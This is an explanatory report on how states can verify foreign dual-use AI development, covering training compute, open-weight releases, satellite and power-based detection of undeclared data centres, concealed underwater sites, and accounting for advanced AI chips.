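# Verifying Foreign Dual-Use AI Development, and Whether Defence Requires the Same Tools

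## What has to be verified, and why restriction and defence depend on it

Dual-use AI refers to AI systems or capabilities that serve civilian or protective purposes but can also be used for attacks or weapons development. Most technologies are dual-use to some degree, and governments have long managed this in nuclear power, chemistry and rocketry through intelligence gathering, export controls and treaties with inspections. With AI, they face three linked problems. They want to know whether another country is developing undisclosed dangerous systems. They want restrictions on such systems to hold, but a restriction fails once a developer publishes a capable model for anyone to download. And the people who defend computer networks or public health argue that they need the tools their attackers have.

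Finding flaws in software is the clearest example from cybersecurity, because the search is the same whether the aim is to break in through a flaw or to repair it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which one AI system, working on its own, found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some that nobody had planted.

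In biology and chemistry, researchers made trivial changes to a tool meant to design less toxic molecules, and it produced more toxic ones. But many AI-generated designs fail in the laboratory, and turning one into a weapon requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the size of the added danger as substantially uncertain, even where the capability is well documented.

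### Training a model, running it and releasing it

A current AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. Its weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly those units act on one another, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers train the model by feeding it billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. Pre-training, the stage that needs the most computation, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer a request, called inference, does not change the weights and takes far less computation.

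Compute is the amount of calculation used for either activity, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. Analysts compare facilities in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 processor. Suppose, for illustration, that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of the most powerful systems of 2024, would then take about two weeks on 20,000 chips and about fifty years on 16.

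Yet sixteen chips may be enough to run the trained model. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of what open sources can reveal about AI, estimated that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen chips. "Mixture of experts" designs, which divide a model into parts and use only some of them at each step, need seventy-two or more. This is one practitioner's estimate for a minimal installation, and a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would again need a large facility. Still, training takes a thousand or more times as many chips as a minimal installation, and much of the difficulty of verification comes from this difference.

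Training on that scale is hard to hide because it needs buildings, cooling and electricity. In July 2026, Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, held roughly 770,000 chips, which needed nearly one gigawatt of power for computing. Its electricity came from a dedicated gas plant 1.5 kilometres away. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the plant's exhaust with a NASA satellite instrument. This establishes that a physical trace exists, but it shows much less about whether an unknown site in another country could be found, because the researchers knew where to look and the instrument's hourly coverage is of the contiguous United States. The trace also weakens if a developer divides the work among sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that several sites of perhaps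 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run.

Copying a finished model takes only storage and a network connection, because the weights are a file. A foreign programme can therefore download a published model, or steal an unpublished one, and acquire a capability it never trained. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

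How far a model can spread depends on how its developer releases it. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. This is a looser category than open-source software, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code private. Publishing the weights has considerable benefits, because researchers can examine the model, small organisations can adapt it, and hospitals or firms can run it without sending private data to an outside company.

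A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. Anyone determined who has the weights can disable its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained for this purpose. It gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, as an example of a release that nobody can reverse. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual misuse, but a motivated user can find the file elsewhere. The developer also cannot see who is running the model or for what. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that a developer's measures against misuse matter most before release.

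### Existence, capability and purpose

Verification, in the broad sense, means gathering evidence, with or without a state's cooperation, on whether its claims about its AI activity are true. It covers three different questions, and answering one may help little with the others.

Determining whether an undisclosed programme exists is the verification task closest to traditional intelligence work. Part of this task is finding undeclared facilities, which are computing sites that their owner has not disclosed to verifiers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, which would leave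 inspectors seeing only the machines that a state has chosen to show them. A programme may also be hidden inside a known facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reflects this in its catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, which has one group for covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations and declared chips.

Chips limit how much calculation a programme can do, but they don't settle how capable its models are, because better algorithms keep raising what a developer can get out of a given amount of calculation. Testing the models directly would be more informative, but Scher and Thiergart list three conditions for trusting a test of another country's model: the tested model must be the one actually in use, the procedure must not leak either side's secrets, and the test must measure what it claims to measure. The science of such tests is young,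 so the last condition could fail even between states that cooperate fully.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to verify, because the machine may contain no evidence of it. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) uses a conversion rate to describe how distinguishable civilian and military uses are. If an x percent rise in civilian capability produces a y percent rise in military capability, a ratio y/x close to 1 means that the two uses are nearly indistinguishable. Military capability has no agreed unit, so the ratio is more useful for ranking cases than for measuring them. Drones rank as fairly distinguishable, because military and commercial drones run on different models from those of the leading AI companies. Scientific and engineering research ranks near the other end, because a weapons laboratory and a university would want much the same model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control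 for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, partly because a state has to reveal more to prove its innocence when an inspector is less able to tell two uses apart from outside.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies this parallel and another between accounting for uranium and accounting for advanced chips. But Baker also finds that some violations of an AI agreement might be visible only in source code, hardware or the models themselves, whereas nuclear arms control never had to verify how anyone used information technology.

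Colossus 2 shows that answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Its existence is public, and outsiders can estimate how many chips it has and how much power it needs. They can't tell from those figures which models its owner trains there or what a customer will do with them. Anyone can test what a published Chinese model does, but the test can't show whether its developer has a stronger one that it hasn't released.

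### What a state can learn alone, and what it needs others to permit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent each one requires. National technical means, a term from arms control, are methods that a state can use alone. Access-dependent methods need permission from the state under suspicion. Hardware-dependent methods need rules about how manufacturers build advanced chips, so they need agreement from the countries where those manufacturers operate. The paper also gives a way to evade each method.

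| Group | Method | What it could reveal | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Underground sites; heat pumped into a large body of water |
| | Whistleblowers | Inside knowledge of a site or project | Secrecy rules; a very small staff |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use typical of many chips | A data centre inside a power plant |
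| | Customs data | Unexplained imports of chips | Local manufacture; older chips |
| | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | Number, type and activity of chips | Concealed hardware; doctored logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | Quantity and type of chips produced | Concealed production capacity |
| | AI developer inspections | Code, training records, staff testimony | Work moved to an unregistered organisation |
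| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Movement of chips | Altered chips; a false location signal |
| | Chip-based reporting | Prohibited use of a chip | Altered firmware; training spread over many sites |

The boundary of the first group is less firm than it appears in the table. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring as something a state can do alone, because it might obtain another country's grid data by espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten say this method needs the electricity supplier's cooperation, and that aerial surveillance depends on access to airspace. Of the physical methods they assess in detail, only satellite observation needs no one's permission.

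The evidence for the scheme is mostly analogy with other fields. Wasil and colleagues compiled the scheme from published work and informal interviews, and call it an initial step. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states tell it about nuclear sites. The New START treaty allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Nvidia once sold graphics chips whose built-in software could detect that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Each precedent makes a method more plausible, but none involved a state trying to hide an AI programme. Methods that depend on mechanisms built into chips are also weaker because millions of advanced chips already in use lack them.

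The ten methods are not equally useful for answering the three questions. National technical means mainly help to establish existence. Evidence about capability and purpose comes chiefly from inspecting developers, reading their records and interviewing their staff, all of which require consent. The scheme covers unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, but Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of unauthorised use, which may need only a handful of chips, to later research.

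An agreement would also give a verifier a declaration to check, which intelligence work lacks. No such agreement binds the two leading AI powers. After their September 2026 summit, the United States and China planned a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a notification mechanism was possible but did not expect comprehensive governance. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. For now, each government depends largely on what it can find out on its own.

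### From uncertainty about rivals to the demand for defensive tools

One argument connects verification, restriction and defence. States cannot fully verify what foreign AI programmes exist, what they can do and what they are for, and nobody can recall a capable model after its weights are public. Defenders must therefore plan for opponents who have such tools, whatever restrictions their own government imposes. Many also conclude that defenders need equivalent tools. Each step in this argument needs testing, and some steps are stronger than others.

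Incomplete verification leaves room for a hidden programme but is not evidence that one exists, and a very large cluster is difficult to conceal. Even so, the possibility alone can shape policy. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Evaluations over the past year had consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, but the worry shifted to advantages that the tests might have missed. If no finding could ever settle the worry, better verification would not settle it either. That is a serious objection to arguing from uncertainty alone, but a government that accepts a limit on its own developers still needs evidence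 of whether its rivals observe the same limit.

The link about open release is firmer, since nobody in this literature describes a way to recall published weights. Its importance depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already create. A model that only repeats what attackers can easily get elsewhere adds little, although Bengio and colleagues caution that many small additions can add up to a large one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still don't assess marginal risk systematically. Open release also changes what has to be verified. Any state or criminal group with enough hardware can have a published capability, so a defender can assume that an opponent has at least that much. How far a secret programme has moved beyond that minimum remains uncertain. In early 2026, researchers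 estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the open ones.

Defenders who must plan against a tool do not necessarily need the same tool. In cybersecurity, the case for having it is easy to see, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly strict safeguards can hamper defenders while attackers run open-weight models offline. In biology, by contrast, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous sequence without having the model that designed it.

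## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it draws into heat, which it has to remove day and night. Most methods of finding one from outside therefore detect the power supply, the cooling equipment or the heat itself. Apart from satellite observation, most of these methods need access that a state hiding a facility has good reason to refuse.

### What cameras can see from above

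Ordinary satellite cameras record reflected sunlight, so they show only the outside of a building, and only in daylight and clear weather. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the non-profit research institute maps AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units stand beside the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows along the walls. A substation links the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey lot full of metal frames, but in China it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

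Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to pick out these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Coarser images are free, frequent and good enough to show land clearing and new roofs. The Federation's analyst used both kinds to follow a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from 3 April 2025 showed unfinished foundations. On 21 April the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete, but later images showed them only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the term, but the images let outsiders check its claim.

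But the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images much better for following construction at a known site than for finding unknown sites, and doubts that analysts could always recognise even a very large data centre without knowing its location.

Aircraft and drones provide finer detail and can view a building from the side. In 2025, photographs from a flight over Colossus, an older site in the same city as Colossus 2, showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for only 15. After public complaints, the company began to dismantle the extra turbines. Such flights are easy to arrange over Memphis, but a country can close its airspace to them. They also show only a building's exterior.

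Thermal cameras record emitted heat, so they could help to show whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this purpose. Thermal imaging from orbit is less developed. The Federation proposes it for future research and points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across. Many other industrial buildings also give off heat, so even a sharp thermal image may not distinguish a data centre from them.

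### How Epoch AI finds and confirms sites

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from leads in company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For instance, after reading in the *New York Times* that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Local permits may then provide details that images lack, such as the number of diesel generators and how much power each supplies.

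The next step is to estimate electrical power from the cooling equipment. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that the team often has little other information about power, and that estimates of compute and cost follow from it. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, then use the specifications of several hundred commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The calculation is:

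power for computing = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment use gives an approximate number of chips.

For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the method gave 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. In less direct comparisons, the estimates fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These results are encouraging, but Epoch AI adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference data, and the product specifications would allow an error of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

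The method also works at a distance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing power. In satellite images, coloured smears over the cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning, and condensed water vapour above some towers suggested they were still running months later. The researchers also compared three estimates for the four main buildings, one of which was not yet operating. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, these were 286 MW based on the cooling equipment, 304 MW based on the substation and 230 MW based on the backup generators. But Huawei had itself announced the site, and the chip count relies on Huawei's estimated sales as well as the images. For another site in the same region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents but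 describes the chips only as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Epoch AI's coverage of data centres has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 American sites in November 2025, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the share was 44%, across 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

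The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later and acknowledges that it can miss obscure ones and the many below 100 MW. The 46% also does not measure how well the same methods would work against a state that wanted to hide its data centres, because most of the companies in the database publish press releases and apply for permits.

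### How the signal fades as facilities shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well each method would work at 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They assumed roughly one megawatt per thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so the assumption is slightly low, but this makes little difference when each size is ten times the next.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide |
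|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Part of the 10 MW group below |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 above this power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 above this power |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 above this power |

A 10 MW data centre stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for its building. Cooling towers become economic only above 5 to 10 MW, while 10,000 chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

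At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the contrast with ordinary buildings has mostly gone. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, with outdoor units similar to those on 43% of American commercial buildings. The counts in the table also understate the difficulty, because they cover only known data centres and probably miss some that companies run for themselves and some in China. A real search would also have to consider ordinary buildings.

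The evidence that satellites can find 10,000-chip sites comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest facility anyone could find, and intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers.

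The figure could also be optimistic. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside, so a site well above the limit may lack the feature most useful for identifying it. OpenAI's much larger site in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers, so a 10 MW site need not have cooling towers either. It would need about ten chillers, which is still a lot for a small building but less distinctive. Analysts also cannot tell from a program's success in recognising data centres how many hospitals and factories it would wrongly flag across a whole country.

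### Electricity, signals and vibration

Electricity records are another source of evidence, because a data centre's demand stays high and nearly flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Aluminium smelters, cold stores and telephone exchanges also have flat demand. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has identified 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 MW. A utility can see a 10 MW demand but can't tell from it what the customer is doing, and a 0.1 MW demand doesn't look unusual.

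If a utility won't share its records, satellite images can partly replace them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that even public images show the transmission lines that supply industrial plants with power demand comparable to a data centre's. It adds that governments could share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because the data are less sensitive.

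A facility that generates its own power does not appear in utility records, whatever its size. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors already produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, and conclude that covert generation on that scale may be possible. The power plant could still leave traces, such as the exhaust from Colossus 2's gas plant.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, would miss most of the data that chips exchange during training, because it travels over the building's internal network. Traffic to the outside is light and irregular, and a facility with no outside connection has none. Communications between people may be more revealing. Scher and Thiergart suggest directing surveillance at AI developers, data centres and chip producers, and combining it with information from spies, leaks and interviews. Koopmanschap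 and Barten don't give a size below which signals intelligence fails, but they note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of every kind.

Other sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, noise, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. They have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. They are most useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see, although damping the machinery could weaken the signal there too.

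### What a site of each size could train

How much these limits matter depends on what a site could do before anyone found it.

*Illustration 1: from chips to training compute.* Suppose that a state runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, that each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

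Each smaller size in the table below gives a tenth of the one above it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, with one setting the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

| Chips | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |
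| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10²³ | 9½ months | 8 years | 790 years |

If the limit is 10²⁷, finding every site with at least 10,000 chips would be more than enough, because a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to break the agreement. But a site with only 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁴ in a month, and its cooling equipment would look normal on a hospital. The draft treaty mentioned above sets this stricter limit and would also monitor groups of 16 or more H100s, far too few for these methods to find from outside.

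The times are approximate. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the illustration assumes, so the times could halve. Several small sites working together would shorten them further. The limits will probably have to fall as algorithms improve, and some biological models already need little compute.

### Deliberate concealment

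The detection limits given so far assume no concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress how uncertain this range is. Their only upper limit, on the order of a million chips, comes from the number of chips that nobody has yet traced to an owner.

Researchers have studied the sea floor more closely than any other hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and they failed at about one eighth the rate of servers on land. Seawater makes cooling easy, and existing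 undersea power cables carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW that such a site would need.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a large data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Software can handle some interruptions by moving work to other machines, but technicians fix many network faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed vessel underwater. A wealthy state could install a lot of spare equipment instead and accept the cost and delay. Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only if concealment were the main purpose.

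Such a site would be hard to find once it was running. In most coastal waters, its heat would disperse before it warmed the surface measurably, and neither ordinary cameras nor radar can detect a structure 30 metres down. A microphone could pick up the hum of its transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres. That generally means inside the country's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

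Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Satellites can track the roughly 60 ships in the world that lay undersea cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables. The site would also need pressure-resistant hulls similar to those of full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and the shipyards are large and well known. Repair ships would have to keep coming back. These signs help only if someone is watching at the time, because a cable laid before an agreement began, or under cover of ordinary commercial work, might go unnoticed.

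Teague and colleagues consider underground and industrial sites more likely than underwater ones. Technicians can reach the machines in a mine or an excavated cavity, and the construction can pass for mining or civil engineering. An ordinary industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff look normal there. Both kinds of site may be easier to detect in operation than one on the seabed, but Teague and colleagues expect the greater difficulty of hiding underwater construction to outweigh this. The comparison is a judgement, since they made detailed estimates only for the underwater case.

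### False leads and empty searches

*Illustration 2: false alarms.* Suppose analysts screen 30,000 candidate sites, the top of the estimated range for data centres above 0.1 MW, and ten of them are undeclared facilities. If the screening method finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites, the analysts get eight real leads and about 300 false ones, so roughly one lead in 38 is real.

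A second method can shorten the list. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about three false leads and six of the ten real sites remain, and the other four real sites are missed. But the mistakes may not be independent. Cold stores have both large chillers and a flat demand for power, so both methods might well flag them, leaving many more than three false leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes satellite images and other open sources as especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A government that cannot inspect the sites may have to live with an unresolved list.

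*Illustration 3: a search that finds nothing.* Suppose that an intelligence agency puts the chance of a hidden site in some region at 10%, and that its search would find such a site 80% of the time. The search finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of a site as

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 2%.

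Here 0.20 is the chance that the search misses a site that exists, and the 1 reflects the simplifying assumption that it never reports a site that doesn't. Out of a thousand such regions, a hundred have a site, and the search misses 20 of them. The other 900 have none, so 920 searches find nothing, and 20 of those are wrong.

A second search with the same success rate, and with blind spots unrelated to the first, would miss only four of those 20 sites, and the chance would fall to about 0.4%. If the second search had exactly the same blind spots, it would miss all 20 and the chance would stay at about 2%. Real methods fall in between. For example, if the second search found 30% of the sites that the first had missed, the chance would be about 1.5%.

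Satellites and aircraft provide much of the same information, since both show only the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten treat imagery and power monitoring as independent, which is reasonable if nobody is hiding the facility. But a state that puts its chips underground and generates its own electricity defeats both methods with a single plan.

80% is also a generous estimate for a site of that kind. Koopmanschap and Barten say the combined reach of intelligence agencies is hard to estimate from public information. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding a well-hidden site, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists only from 10% to about 8%.

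## Counting chips and tracing who controls them

A search can miss a building, but the advanced chips inside it came from a factory, and very few factories can make them. Chip accounting starts at those factories and works forward, as a balance:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips traced to known owners − chips lost or worn out

If all the entries are right, no undeclared programme can hold more chips than the result. The method doesn't show where the chips are, but a state can't defeat it by putting them underground or generating its own electricity.

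### Why the count is possible

Most stages of making an advanced AI chip depend on just one to three companies worldwide. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. TSMC also dominates packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit.

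Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production at any plant where they could not. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. Less advanced chips would be easier to make in secret, but the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. They assess only technical feasibility, and a government might refuse inspectors for commercial or political reasons even where inspection would work.

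Such tracking would cover only new chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore also proposes a separate effort to locate chips already sold, using mandatory reporting, intelligence and short-notice inspections.

### The balance in 2026

No inspectorate tracks AI chips today, so the available figures come mainly from company accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, whose data run to about the end of 2025.

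| Entry | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Remainder | 4.5 | 22% |
| Part of the remainder sold to Chinese customers | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Part of the remainder with other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million in the same unit. The difference matters to anyone looking for physical chips, because Google's newest processor in the data counts as about 2.3 H100s. A gap of a million H100-equivalents could therefore be as few as 435,000 chips of that type.

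"Traced" also overstates what the researchers can do, because they estimate statistically how many chips each company owns and don't follow any particular chip. Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, but it has said that its four or five largest customers provide roughly half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, such as one that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. It then checks the result against what each company says it spent on buildings and equipment, and runs simulations to find the range of plausible values.

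The remainder of 4.5 million could include chips used by an undeclared programme, but most of it has an ordinary explanation. It includes chips held by smaller companies that Epoch AI knows about, such as Tesla, and by buyers that nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of it with more work, which would leave on the order of a million. To hold all of those in one hidden cluster, a single party would have to own nearly every untraced chip in the world and find about a gigawatt of electricity. Many private firms have no reason to publish their purchases, so the gap would exist even if nobody were hiding anything. Its size limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but is not evidence that one exists.

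The accounts add up sales, so they still count chips that have since failed, which makes the true limit lower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out manufacturers' unsold stock, which could raise the limit. It records a sale when the hardware reaches the manufacturer's immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not start work in a data centre until months later. The total also goes out of date quickly, since Nvidia shipped almost three times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024.

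*Illustration 4: a small error in a large entry.* Suppose that the true total is 20.2 million but the traced figure is 5% too high. About 785,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven clusters of 100,000, then move into the remainder. This raises the remainder by more than a sixth, from 4.5 million to 5.3 million. A mistake about how many processors Google has made for itself does not affect the remainder, because Epoch AI assigns them all to Google and the total and the traced figure therefore change equally. Mistakes about who bought Nvidia's chips do not cancel out in this way.

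The million is also the wrong figure for a government worried specifically about China. Epoch AI does not break down ownership among Chinese customers, so a hidden Chinese programme could use some of the 1.12 million chips in the Chinese total as well as chips missing from it.

### Smuggled chips and older stock

Epoch AI's figure for China does not include smuggled chips. These chips were first sold to lawful buyers, so Epoch AI probably counts them under "other" or even under a named company. It cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, with significant uncertainty. For 2025, it cites several reports of shipments worth several billion dollars or more, or at least tens of thousands of chips.

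These numbers are small beside the national totals. A hundred thousand H100s would be about 0.5% of the world's stock and 9% of China's recorded share, and the real proportions are lower because an A100 is slower than an H100. Epoch AI reasonably concludes that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to approach the American companies. But much smaller quantities matter to a verifier looking for a hidden programme. By the arithmetic of Illustration 1, 100,000 H100s in one place could exceed the two lowest of the four proposed training limits, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, within about three days, though the estimate does not suggest that one buyer has gathered that many.

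Individual cases have so far added little to the chip count. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Even a conviction would prove only the shipments that investigators had caught.

Older chips are also hard to trace. Nvidia sold A100s to China before the United States restricted them, and later sold the A800, H800 and H20, which were designed to fit the export limits. Epoch AI estimates these sales from Nvidia's reported revenue, so the chips are in the Chinese total, but a sales estimate can't show where they are now. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their balance. They leave open whether enough of these could be used to break an agreement, and warn that new training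 methods that need less communication between machines could make consumer hardware more useful.

### Chips made in China

Foreign sales records become less informative as China makes more of its own chips. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new computing power in China, partly because official Nvidia exports had paused after Washington tightened its controls on the H20. Epoch AI bases this comparison on the chips' rated speed, which may not match their performance in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's usefulness also depends on memory and software, which a count in H100-equivalents leaves out.

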